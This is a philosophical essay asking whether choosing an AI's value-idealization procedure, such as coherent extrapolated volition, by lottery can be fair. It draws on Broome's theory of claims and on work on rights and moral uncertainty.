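# Who Has a Claim When an AI's Value-Idealization Procedure Is Chosen by Lottery

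## Value-idealization procedures and the proposal to draw one by lot

People often want things they would stop wanting if they knew more. A man with a peanut allergy who unknowingly orders a dish containing peanuts does not want that dish in any sense a friend would care about. Idealizing someone's values means moving from what the person wants now to what they would want under better conditions, such as having more information, thinking for longer, or being free of a passing fit of anger. A value-idealization procedure is a specified way of doing this for one person or for a group. A full specification covers what the better conditions are, who does the reflecting and, for a group, how to get from many people's results to one.

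These procedures interest people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the aims that people would want them to have. People's present wishes are a poor guide to those aims, since people are often misinformed and want incompatible things. So some writers propose that a very powerful AI act on idealized values instead. But there are many ways to idealize values, they may well give different results, and it is hard to see what would make one of them the right one. A possible response is to pick the procedure by lottery and call the choice fair for that reason.

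### Coherent extrapolated volition and idealizing subjectivism

The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to get the box with the diamond.

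One fact is enough to correct Fred's mistake, but the full proposal applies several corrections at once, to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, and thinking faster would correct bad reasoning. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.

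The clause "more the people we wished we were" covers conflicts inside a person. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to murder Steve and gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together accounts for how people change one another's minds, which a model of each person deciding alone would miss.

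The AI then looks for agreement among the extrapolated people, considering how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, and it should be easier to block agreement than to create it. In the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdraws these rules because he thinks a starting procedure should not lock in its own method of compromise. Where people do not agree, the AI mostly leaves the matter alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a world where nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a rogue AI but people still differ about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

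CEV is a plan for what to do with a machine. A view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what values are, has the same structure but is more ambitious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would want it, endorse it or care about it after some idealization procedure. Someone who believes that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes can also recommend careful reflection, as a way of finding them. The idealizing subjectivist instead thinks the outcome of the reflection is what makes the thing valuable for that person.

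One can support CEV as a practical plan without accepting any of this. But anyone who believes that the output of the right procedure constitutes a person's values has a special difficulty in choosing a procedure. A surveyor can test two instruments that disagree against a known length, but on this view there is no independent fact about a person's values against which to test two procedures.

### Why the choice of procedure can change the result

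The outcome of an idealization procedure may depend on the order in which a person learns things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist hears about this effect, should the altruist's idealized self read the book? "Full information" suggests yes, and after reading it the idealized self will think it an eye-opener. An idealized self who had not read it might call the same change brainwashing. Even if the procedure eventually includes every book, someone who reads the egoist novel first may respond differently to the rest.

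Arbital gives a smaller example of the same problem. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to predict what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. But the answer might vary a good deal with how the circularity is explained, and in that case Arbital suggests a cruder method, such as letting the person choose among all three toppings at once.

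It also matters who reflects and with whom. Yudkowsky's 2004 definition requires the AI to model people's influence on one another. Arbital's summary describes giving people more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and better self-knowledge, then finding what most of them would want in common. It has no separate clause on growing up together. The two texts could describe the same procedure or different ones, because people are sometimes persuaded by a neighbor's argument that would not have persuaded them if they had considered it alone.

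Procedures can also differ in whose minds they start from. Yudkowsky would start with the humans now alive and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. A procedure that included chimpanzees from the start might never put their inclusion to that vote.

A designer also has to choose how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he or she is now, and he accepts that with enough distance the extrapolated people become incomprehensible. If there were an 80% probability that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can follow, he would let this count against destroying existing cheesecakes but would not let it push present people to fill their lives with cheesecake. That seems sensible, but it is a judgment about how much influence to give distant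 extrapolations, and a designer with a different temperament would give them more or less.

All the reasonable settings may still lead to the same result. Yudkowsky leaves open whether different starting definitions would settle into different stable end points, each the best by its own standard, or converge on one. Nobody has run such a procedure on actual people, so the case for divergence rests on examples like the novel and on the ordinary observation that people's values depend on whom they meet and when.

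Recent work on alignment does not rely on extrapolated values converging. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a precursor of its own approach, declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define a unique, static target, and separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. On that division, choosing an idealization procedure is at least partly a normative problem, so more data about people would not settle it. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that not even extrapolated wishes could override. Such a floor would rule out some results but still leave many procedures to choose from.

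If the procedures do diverge, the choice among them starts to look arbitrary. Facts about the world do not seem to settle it, because whether to consult people when they are calm or when they are passionate, or how much weight to give consistency against strong intuition, is already a question about values. A person's present opinions about how to reflect might help, but they often conflict and could be as mistaken as the person's other opinions. Asking what the person would think after idealization already requires a choice of procedure. The approval of people who have gone through a procedure is not enough to justify it either, since people who had been thoroughly brainwashed would approve of the brainwashing.

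The arbitrariness becomes a practical worry when one party chooses the procedure. Yudkowsky calls it "gerrymandering" when a designer searches through acceptable procedures for one that suits the designer especially well. He would allow perhaps three tries. Picking one option out of three gives the designer about 1.6 bits of influence over the outcome, where one bit is the influence in a choice between two options. Picking one out of sixteen gives four bits, and he thinks a designer should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

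### Drawing the procedure at random

In a lottery, the designers list the procedures they find acceptable, draw one and use it. They can still shape the list, but they cannot steer the draw toward a favorite. From this it is easy to conclude that the draw is fair and nobody has grounds for complaint, because every procedure had a chance.

The proposal to choose a value-idealization procedure by lot has no standard source, though lotteries often appear in related discussions. Yudkowsky notes that an AI's development might depend on its random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start off a program's random choices, and offers to roll thirteen six-sided dice for them and auction the dice on eBay afterwards. He is more or less joking, but his serious point is that there is no use in fighting over a choice that nobody has a reason to make one way or the other. People can, however, have strong reasons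 to prefer one value-idealization procedure to another.

Arbital's coin toss comes closer. Two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, you bring that. If not, you look for one that the first person likes and the second is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". The lottery settles a conflict between people who want different things, and it is used only after the search for an option they both like has failed.

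Some versions of CEV also use a draw among people as a threat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested handling conflicts of value through an imaginary parliament whose delegates bargain, and in his original version each participant has some chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this arrangement. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else's life a hell, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary dictator's rule would be good. For everyone else, the draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would give up nearly everything to avoid the draw, and the 1% could demand that they do.

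A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that the problem does not need cosmic stakes and could arise among five people if one of them is a sadist. Another replies that true fanatics are rare and that most would not endorse their cruelty on reflection. The objection is to what the draw might bring about, so even a perfectly fair lottery could be reckless.

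Carlsmith also mentions random choice as a way to handle disagreement among idealized selves, alongside averaging them or having them vote. He adds that all these methods bring back the question of which procedure to choose, since one can ask why we should draw lots rather than vote. An appeal to fairness looks like an answer to that.

### The example

Suppose an AI is to act on the idealized values of 100 people, and that three procedures are on the list.

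- Procedure A has each person reflect alone with full information and then combines the results.
- Procedure B takes what the people converge on after long deliberation together.
- Procedure C has chosen advisers model what each person would want.

Of the 100 people, 60 favor A, 30 favor B and 10 favor C. Here, favoring a procedure means currently preferring that the AI use it. The count has to be of present opinions, because working out what people would favor after idealization would require using one of the procedures on the list.

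Suppose the AI must decide whether to dam a river. Under A, people study the facts on their own, 55 favor a large dam and 45 oppose any dam, so the AI follows the majority and builds the large one. Under B, the people who would lose their homes get to speak to the others, and after some years everyone settles on a smaller dam upstream. Under C, the advisers judge that most people would eventually defer to the residents, so no dam is built. A, B and C are not guaranteed to differ like this, but if they always agreed, it would hardly matter which one the AI used.

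One proposal is to choose the procedure by lottery. Drawing among the procedures with equal odds gives A, B and C a one-in-three chance each. Drawing one of the 100 people at random and using the procedure that person favors gives A a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10%. A supporter of either lottery could call it fair, but C's ten supporters have a one-in-three chance of getting their procedure under the first and a one-in-ten chance under the second.

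A fair lottery must presumably be fair to someone. According to the philosopher John Broome, a lottery is fair because it treats claims equally, where a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. When the good is the use of a value-idealization procedure, the claims might belong to the procedures, with A, B and C each having a claim to be selected. They might instead belong to the 100 people, each with a claim to the use of the procedure he or she favors, or at least to a say in which one the AI uses. Or no one might have a claim, in which case "fair" must either mean something else here or mean nothing.

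No published work seems to directly address who has a claim when an AI's value-idealization procedure is chosen by lottery. Philosophers writing about fair lotteries usually have in mind things like school places or rescue from an island, and those writing about idealization mostly ask which procedure deserves trust. Any answer therefore applies theories of fairness outside their usual range, and the philosophers who devised them might not accept every step.

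## Broome's account of claims, proportional satisfaction and lotteries

Broome developed his theory of fairness from the question of when, if ever, fairness requires choosing at random among candidates for a good when there is not enough for all of them. He raised this question in *Selecting people randomly* (1984), where he argued that a utilitarian approach, which looks only at the total well-being an action produces, cannot answer it adequately. Philosophers usually discuss the version of the theory in his later paper, *Fairness* (1990). In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Christian Piller quotes both papers closely and defends the theory against critics who, he thinks, have mostly misread it.

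Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that two equally ill patients, Ruth and Sam, both need, and curing either would do the same amount of good. In the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either of them, so a utilitarian who accepts that theory has no reason to toss a coin rather than give Ruth the dose. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that this conflicts with people's sense of fairness, since the coin toss seems better. Piller presents Broome's theory as an explanation of why Diamond was right.

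### What makes a reason a claim

There may be several reasons to give Ruth the dose. She is ill and has come to the hospital, which owes her treatment. She may also be a surgeon who would save other patients if she recovered. That is a reason to treat her, but it is not a duty the hospital owes to her, so on Broome's definition it gives her no claim.

A need or a possible benefit is not enough to create a claim. Piller gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. This person might have a claim on a neighbor whom he has helped in the past, but very few people owe him an onion. Children, however, have a claim to their parents' attention, and students have a claim to proper teaching.

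Broome does not offer a complete account of where claims come from. He mentions needs, general rights such as a right to life, and debts of gratitude, and he allows several of these to combine in one claim. He also leaves open what a person has a claim to, which can affect how strong the claim is. Piller imagines a young patient and an old patient who both need scarce life-saving treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger. If they only have a claim to medical attention, the difference in age does not matter. Anyone who applies the theory therefore has to make an ethical judgment first.

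We would need to make a similar judgment in the example of the 100 people and three value-idealization procedures, if any of those people have claims. If each person has a claim to a say in which procedure the AI uses, the 100 claims look equal. If each has a claim to protection of whatever the AI's decisions put at risk, the people whose homes a dam would flood seem to have stronger claims than people who live on a hill.

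Claims also differ from side constraints, which are absolute limits on what anyone may do. If a prohibition on torture is a side constraint, torture is wrong no matter what it would achieve. But on Broome's account, the hospital may be right to leave someone with a claim untreated, because other goods can outweigh fairness.

Within the theory of fairness, however, Broome does not allow adding claims together or weighing them against one another, because he thinks this would fail to recognize people's separateness. If one patient has a claim to a drug and two others have equally strong claims, the two claims do not combine into a larger claim that beats the single one. Piller argues that we do not need a special theory of the nature of claims to explain this, because fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims, and helping the two patients but not the one treats equal claims unequally,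 whatever the numbers.

### Satisfying claims and treating them equally

According to Broome, claims create two separate requirements. The first, which he calls the satisfaction requirement, is that whoever controls a good should satisfy the claims on it, other things being equal. He places this requirement in his general moral theory, outside fairness. It allows claims to be added up, so satisfying two is better than satisfying one. The second requirement comes from fairness and concerns how each claimant is treated compared with the others. In the simplest case, where all the claims are equally strong, fairness requires only that the distributor treat the claimants equally.

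This makes fairness a relation between people. We cannot tell whether Ruth and Sam are equally rich by looking only at Ruth's bank account. In the same way, Piller says, we cannot tell whether someone was treated fairly without knowing how others with claims fared.

It follows that giving the good to no one can be perfectly fair. Suppose a doctor can treat either one patient or two others, and all three have equally strong claims. Whichever she does, someone goes untreated while someone with an equal claim is treated. If she treats nobody, all three fare the same. Broome accepts this result. In the 1984 paper he writes that candidates who all get the same amount of the good have received perfect fairness "however large or small the amount may be", and in 1990 he adds that the amount can be zero.

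The doctor should still treat someone, because the benefit to the patients outweighs the unfairness. The satisfaction requirement also explains why a doctor with enough of a drug for everyone ought to treat all the patients, even though treating none of them would be equally fair.

Many people would still call it unfair to give everyone nothing. Brad Hooker describes a man who owes money to two people and burns it instead of paying either. Piller gives a similar example in which a lecturer secretly marks essays by rolling dice. Every student has the same claim to proper marking and the lecturer treats them all alike, so on Broome's account the marking is fair.

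Piller agrees that the students have a serious complaint, but he thinks it is that the marking is unjust, and that a concept that only compares people would still be useful. Suppose the lecturer made an exception for one student, read that student's essay carefully and gave it a poor mark. This student could object to having missed the chance of a lucky roll, which is a different objection from the one the other students have. Piller also recalls that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom the police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University, reportedly said that beating innocent protesters was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten.

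The dice example shows that there are two distinct complaints, but not that the word "fairness" applies to only one of them. Piller himself says that ordinary usage would equally allow us to call the marking unfair, so much of this disagreement is about terminology. Some philosophers have deeper doubts about whether fairness concerns claims in the way Broome suggests.

Hooker also doubts that claims form a well-defined class of moral reasons alongside benefits and side constraints. Piller replies that the theory does not need such a class. Meeting a patient's need for medicine is a benefit like any other, and the need can also be the source of a claim. That claim gives a doctor reason both to give this patient the medicine and to treat patients with equal claims alike.

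On Broome's account, an AI that ignored the idealized values of all 100 people would not be treating any of them unfairly. It might still neglect claims that it, or its designers, ought to satisfy, so someone who objects to an AI's choice of procedure may have a good complaint that is not about fairness.

### Romeo's debts and the size of a claim

When claims are unequal, Broome holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". He does not mean the proportion to be very exact. Equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and even the weaker claims require some. Piller points out that the rule for equal claims does not entail this general principle, since one could also hold that equal claims require equal treatment and that the strongest claim wins whenever claims differ. But if two people make something together and one contributes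 somewhat more, giving that person all of it seems unfair, and Broome's principle explains why.

*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann 2024) illustrates the principle with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. If he pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, each gets back half of what he is owed. This seems like the fair division, but on Broome's account it is just as fair for Romeo to pay them 5 and 15 and keep the other 20, because both claims are still satisfied equally, at a quarter each. Paying them nothing is equally fair too. If Romeo pays them 20 each, Abram gets everything he is owed and Benvolio gets only a third, which is unfair.

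Broome can still appeal to the satisfaction requirement to say that Romeo ought to pay out all 40, because (10, 30) satisfies both claims better than (5, 15) does.

The example depends on the difference between a claim's strength and its amount. The strength of a claim is how strong the reason to satisfy it is compared with the reasons to satisfy other people's claims. The amount is what it would take to satisfy it fully. Wintein and Heilmann say that Abram's claim has an amount of 20 and Benvolio's has an amount of 60, but that the two claims are equally strong because Romeo promised to repay both men. Someone who equated strength with amount would wrongly conclude that Benvolio's claim is three times as strong as Abram's. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* criticizes the philosopher Benjamin Curtis for treating a claim as nothing more than its amount in his theory of fairness.

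A claim cannot be more than 100% satisfied. If Romeo gave Abram 30, Abram's claim would be fully satisfied and the extra 10 would be a gift.

In a second example from Wintein and Heilmann, Anna has worked on a joint project one day a week and Beta three days a week over the same period. They split up when the project is worth 20, and Rachel has to divide the money. Both have a claim to the full 20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong as Anna's, so the fair division gives Anna 5 and Beta 15. Abram and Anna each get a third of what the other person gets, Abram because his claim is smaller and Anna because hers is weaker.

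Abram and Anna also differ in what they can complain about. Romeo owes Abram 20 no matter who else he owes, so if Abram gets 10, he is still 10 short. Wintein and Heilmann call this an absolute claim. Anna has a claim to part of the 20, and the size of that part depends on how her claim compares with Beta's. They call this a notional claim. If Anna gets 5, she has received her fair share and has no complaint.

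Groups can also have claims. Rachel owes the whole 20 to Anna and Beta together, because they produced it together. Suppose she gave 2 to Anna and 6 to Beta and kept the other 12. Beta would get three times as much as Anna, which would match the strengths of their claims, but the group would get only 8 of the 20 it is owed. The group's claim is absolute, although each member's claim is notional.

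Wintein and Heilmann use these distinctions to build a theory that departs from Broome's. They think fairness has an absolute side as well as a comparative one. On their theory, a distributor must satisfy absolute claims as far as possible without giving anyone more than they have a claim to. The distributor must also satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, but the absolute requirement takes priority when the two conflict. So (10, 30) is fair and (5, 15) is not, because Romeo could satisfy both absolute claims better by paying out the other 20. Hooker and several other philosophers also want fairness to include some concern for whether people get what they are owed.

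The two theories can recommend the same action to Romeo, since Broome also thinks claims ought to be satisfied. But if Romeo keeps 20, Abram and Benvolio can complain of unfairness under Wintein and Heilmann's theory, while under Broome's they have to object on other grounds.

Neither theory was designed for value-idealization procedures, but the distinction between absolute and notional claims matters there too. Suppose each of the 100 people has an absolute claim to the use of the procedure they favor. Then if the AI uses A, the 40 people who favor B or C do not get what they are owed, however the AI chose A. If their claims are notional, each person is owed only a part of something that all of them share, such as influence over the choice. The losers of a lottery might then have received everything they were owed, but only if a chance of winning can be a share of the good.

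### Why a lottery is better than a gift and worse than nothing

Romeo could divide his money, but a hospital cannot usefully divide a single dose that would cure either Ruth or Sam. Their claims are equally strong, and the hospital has three options.

The hospital could simply give the dose to Ruth. She gets the drug and Sam does not, so the outcome is unequal. The hospital has also treated them unequally in a second way, because Sam never had a chance of getting it.

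The hospital could toss a coin. Only one of the two patients would get the drug, so the outcome would still be unequal. But each would have a 50% chance beforehand, and in this respect the hospital would treat their equal claims equally. Piller says this is why Broome thinks a lottery is fairer than giving the good directly to someone.

The hospital could also give the dose to nobody. Ruth and Sam would then have the same outcome and the same chance of getting the drug, zero. This would be completely fair, so a lottery is only second best as far as fairness goes. But wasting the drug would usually be terrible, and the benefit of curing one patient justifies some unfairness. A lottery provides that benefit with less unfairness than picking Ruth would.

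The argument for a lottery therefore depends on a judgment that the benefit of distributing the good outweighs the loss in fairness. Broome offers no formula for this judgment. Piller thinks the benefit is sometimes too small. He imagines two children who cannot agree on what to do on a Sunday afternoon. Their parent offers to settle it by lot, but each child would rather stay at home than see the other win. Piller thinks they have a valid point about fairness. Two companies competing for a public resource might also reasonably prefer that neither get it, since neither would then fall behind the other.

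The same reasoning applies to Cederborg's case of the cruel 1%. If everyone there has an equal claim to have their own values rule, refusing to hold the draw is perfectly fair. It is also better for almost everyone. Broome's theory therefore gives no reason to hold the lottery just because it gives each person an equal chance.

The argument for lotteries applies even when the distributor knows everything about Ruth and Sam, because she still faces two equal claims and one dose. Piller says that an expert who understood fairness would therefore use a lottery too, and not because she couldn't work out which patient deserved the drug.

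When claims are unequal, Broome suggests that each person's chance should ideally be proportional to the strength of their claim. He argues that if two equally hungry people should each have a 50% chance of getting some food, it is implausible that one should have no chance as soon as he is very slightly less hungry. Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could let a very weak claim defeat a very strong one. Piller thinks that Broome recommends weighted lotteries only where the claims are of similar strength.

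Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that in a choice between saving five people and saving one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin. But he thinks you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of saving them overrides fairness. So even if a lottery were the fairest way to choose among value-idealization procedures, it would not follow that an AI's designers should hold one.

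### What "surrogate satisfaction" means

Philosophers disagree about how Broome thinks giving people a chance of getting the good makes a lottery fairer. In the 1990 paper he says that when some unfairness is inevitable, "each person can be given a sort of surrogate satisfaction", because each can have an equal chance of getting the good. He adds that this works only if giving a person a chance counts as "a surrogate satisfaction of her claim".

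One reading is that the chance is a substitute for the good. If Ruth cannot have half of a dose, she can at least have a 50% chance of a whole one. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defend a similar view independently of Broome, saying that a lottery divides an indivisible good probabilistically. If there are G units of the good and P people with equal claims, each person gets a G/P chance of one unit, so with one kidney and four patients, each patient gets a 25% chance.

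Tim Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, attributes this view to Broome and calls it the surrogate satisfaction account. Peter Stone, who defends lotteries for a different reason, that they keep bad reasons out of decisions, also reads Broome as giving people an equal expected amount of the good in place of an equal amount. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, similarly describes Broome's weighted lottery as a surrogate for satisfying the competing claims.

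Henning thinks the view is mistaken. He argues that a chance need not be a benefit just because everyone would rather have one than not. Suppose several hungry people need the same can of food. In one procedure, everyone first receives a can opener, and then one person receives the can. In another, one person receives both the can and an opener. People in the first procedure have good reason to take an opener, since they cannot eat without one if they win. But this gives them no reason to prefer the first procedure to the second, and it would be cruel to tell the losers that at least they had a can opener. Henning does not think chances are exactly like can openers, but he uses the example to show that something can be worth having within one procedure without making that procedure better than others.

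His next example is directly about chances. You and another person are in danger, and a rescuer can save only one of you. Under Procedure One, the rescuer holds a fair lottery. Under Procedure Two, the rescuer saves the person whose name was written earlier on a piece of paper, and you think it is equally likely to be your name or the other person's. Either way, you should think you have a 50% chance of survival. If the chance in the lottery were an additional good, you would have a reason to pay for Procedure One. Henning thinks you have no such reason, and that valuing both the 50% prospect of survival and the chance in the lottery would be double counting.

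Now suppose you think the name on the paper is slightly more likely than not to be yours. Procedure Two then offers you the better prospect of survival. But if a lottery chance has extra value of its own, that value could outweigh a small enough difference, and it would be rational to choose the procedure under which you are more likely to die. Henning takes this to be absurd. He sets aside people who would accept a worse prospect for moral reasons, because the account is meant to explain why there is a moral reason to hold a lottery.

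Chances seem to be worth even less after the draw. Suppose you lose a coin toss, and the authorities then consider voiding it and holding a new lottery in which you would have a lower chance. You would be glad of any new chance, and would not protest that they were taking away the 50% chance you had before. Henning also doubts that anything could be half as good as a rescue for someone who needs one, because a person who is "half saved" is not saved.

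These are good objections to the idea that a chance is a small piece of the good, but they do not damage Broome's argument if, as Piller says, he never relied on that idea. Piller thinks "surrogate satisfaction" has two uses in the 1990 passage. At first it means that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, because it treats people equally in one way and unequally in another. Later it means that giving someone a chance is relevant to whether the distributor has treated equal claims equally. Losing a lottery does not partly satisfy the loser's claim to the good in either sense, so if the coin comes up for Ruth, Sam's claim to the drug is not satisfied at all.

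Piller also argues that the other view does not achieve the equality claimed for it. Once two people have divided a cake, nothing remains to distribute, but after they divide the chances of receiving a drug, one of them still gets the whole drug, so the distribution is unequal.

The 1990 passage supports Henning and Stone, since Broome writes of surrogate satisfaction of "her claim" and makes the lottery's fairness depend on it. The 1984 paper supports Piller. Broome says there that a lottery is imperfectly fair because the treatment is not perfectly equal, and explicitly denies that the reason is that some people do not get the good. Piller's reading also fits better with Broome's view that giving everyone nothing is perfectly fair, which would be a strange view if fairness depended on how much of the good, or of a substitute for it, each claimant received. I think Piller's reading is therefore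 more plausible overall, though he has to treat the wording of the 1990 passage as misleading.

Piller's reading, however, does not explain why equal chances in particular matter. Giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, but Henning's rescuer could also do so by being equally unbiased toward them.

In both readings of Broome, people's claims are to the good itself, here the drug. A simple alternative would be that Ruth and Sam also have claims to an equal chance of getting it, but Henning points out that this would assume the argument's conclusion, that the hospital owes them a lottery. It would also make the word "surrogate" inappropriate, since an equal chance would then fully satisfy the claim to one.

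A claimant must meet different conditions on the two readings. If a chance stands in for the good, a claimant must be able to do better or worse, and must benefit from the mere prospect of doing better. Suppose the AI's designers draw among A, B and C with equal odds and the draw selects A. If the ten people who favor C have claims to its use, each has received a one-in-three chance as partial compensation.

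On Piller's reading, the chance need not be worth anything to the ten and does not compensate them, and their claims to the use of C remain wholly unsatisfied. A claimant need only be someone to whom the designers owe the good and whom they can treat equally or unequally compared with other claimants. Giving equal chances to a list of candidates does not make any of them claimants, because equal chances are fair only to those who already had equal claims to the good.

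## Whether a procedure can itself have a claim

Suppose the AI's designers draw among procedures A, B and C with equal odds and call the draw fair in Broome's sense. The most direct way to defend them is to say that the three procedures have equal claims to be selected, so that equal chances treat those claims equally. A short argument suggests that this defense cannot work:

1. X has a claim only if another party owes X something.
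2. We can owe something to X only if we could wrong X.
3. We could not wrong a procedure.
4. Therefore, a procedure has no claim.

Premise 1 is part of Broome's definition of a claim. If A is cheaper to run than B and less likely to fail halfway, the designers have a reason to use A, but they do not owe it to A to use it.

Premise 2 connects owing with wronging. Someone who borrows ten dollars from a friend and refuses to repay it does something wrong, and also wrongs the friend, who can resent it, ask again or forgive the debt. The premise does not imply that every unmet claim wrongs somebody, so it allows that a hospital with a single dose does not wrong Sam by treating Ruth after a fair coin toss, even though it owed him treatment too. It requires only that Sam be the kind of being the hospital could wrong, and he is.

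Premise 3 is harder to assess because it depends on what makes something capable of being wronged. The two best-known theories of rights give different answers.

### Interests, control and corporations

Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, defends a version of the interest theory, which holds that only beings with interests can have rights. He defines a right as a claim to something and against someone, so his question is close to ours, though his notion of a claim is not exactly Broome's.

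Feinberg uses the Taj Mahal as an example of a thing without rights. Its caretakers have a duty to keep it in repair, and if they neglect it, they deprive people of something valuable. But the building has no wishes, aims or natural direction of growth from which interests could arise, so it has no good of its own and nobody can help or hurt it. The caretakers' duties concern the building but are not owed to it. By contrast, if someone leaves money in trust for a cat and the trustee embezzles it, Feinberg thinks a human representative can assert the cat's right to the money, because the cat has appetites and purposes that the trustee was supposed to serve.

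Procedure A is a set of instructions, so it is more like the Taj Mahal than the cat. The designers might have duties regarding A. If they promise the public to run it as written and then secretly skip a step, they wrong the people who relied on the promise, but nothing bad happens to A.

Feinberg lists natural fulfillments among the sources of interests, but running to its last step seems a poor candidate for a procedure's natural fulfillment. A's last step is where its designers decided to stop. They could add another step tomorrow, and it would be strange to think that they had changed what was good for A.

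The will theory, associated with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, ties rights to control over a duty instead. If you promise your neighbor to water his plants, the plants benefit, but only he can hold you to the promise or release you from it, so you owe the watering to him. An old objection is that infants and animals cannot release anyone from a duty, yet we seem to owe them things.

Feinberg points out that infants bring lawsuits through representatives. Some representatives are mouthpieces who pass on instructions, which an infant or a cat cannot give. Others are experts, such as trustees, who judge for themselves what is good for the person or animal they represent. Nobody could represent procedure A in either way, since it cannot give instructions and has no interests for an expert to serve. Someone might argue publicly for A, but they would be trying to convince the designers that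 A is best for the 100 people or the most accurate.

Corporations are a harder case because they have no feelings, yet people owe them money and they sue to get it. The will theory can explain this easily, because a company's officers have the authority to enforce or forgive a debt. An interest theorist can say that the company's interests come from those of its shareholders, employees and customers. Wintein and Heilmann also allow group claims, as when Rachel owes the whole 20 to Anna and Beta together.

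Not every collection can have a claim, however. Feinberg holds that individual animals have rights but whole species do not. A species has members with interests, but no one can act for it the way a treasurer acts for a company.

A value-idealization procedure has no members or officers. The ten people who favor C could form an association, elect officers and sign a contract with the designers. The association might then have a claim, but it would be distinct from C, because it could agree to give up C in return for a promise that the AI will never flood anyone's home.

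Suppose the designers also think of a procedure D, which none of the 100 people favors. Leaving D off the list might be a mistake, since D could be better than the others, but it is hard to see who could complain of unfair treatment. If a procedure simulated people in enough detail for them to have interests, any claims would belong to those people, not to the procedure.

### Lockhart's equity among moral theories

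Philosophers sometimes write as though abstract things deserved equal treatment, most often in work on moral uncertainty, which concerns what people should do when unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the facts but is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

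Designers who are unsure which value-idealization procedure is right are in a position similar to Alice's. If she must treat moral theories equitably, perhaps they must treat procedures equitably too.

MacAskill and his coauthors defend a default method for such cases. One scores each option on each theory by its choiceworthiness, meaning how strong the reasons are for choosing it, then multiplies each score by one's credence in the theory and picks the option with the highest total. But theories do not come with a common scale. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, favors quadrupling the population even if average wellbeing halves, while average utilitarianism condemns this. Neither theory provides a way to compare the strength of these two verdicts.

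Ted Lockhart proposed a solution in 2000, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any decision, the best available option counts as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This means rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1. Lockhart makes an exception for a theory on which all the options are equally right.

Suppose a planner has 60% credence in a theory on which only people matter and 40% credence in one on which only wildlife matters. She can build a wide road or a narrow road through a marsh. The wide road scores 10 on the people theory and 0 on the wildlife theory, and the narrow one scores 8 and 10. With only two options, the higher-scoring road on each theory gets 1 and the other gets 0. Weighted by her credences, the wide road totals 0.6 and the narrow road 0.4, so she builds the wide road.

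If we add a third plan, for a road that would flood and be useless, it scores 0 on both theories. The people theory's scores now run from 0 to 10, so the narrow road gets 0.8 on that theory instead of 0. Its total rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, while the wide road stays at 0.6. The planner should now build the narrow road, and the only change was the addition of a plan that no one would choose.

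Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, criticizes the principle for this kind of dependence on the available alternatives. He also finds it arbitrary, because the idea of equity gives no more reason to equalize the difference between the best and worst options across theories than the difference between the best and average options.

A more serious objection is that the principle can require people to choose options that are worse on every theory they find plausible. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* summarizes Sepielli's reasoning that the principle compares the same two theories differently in different decisions, and that this inconsistency can lead to a bad combination of choices.

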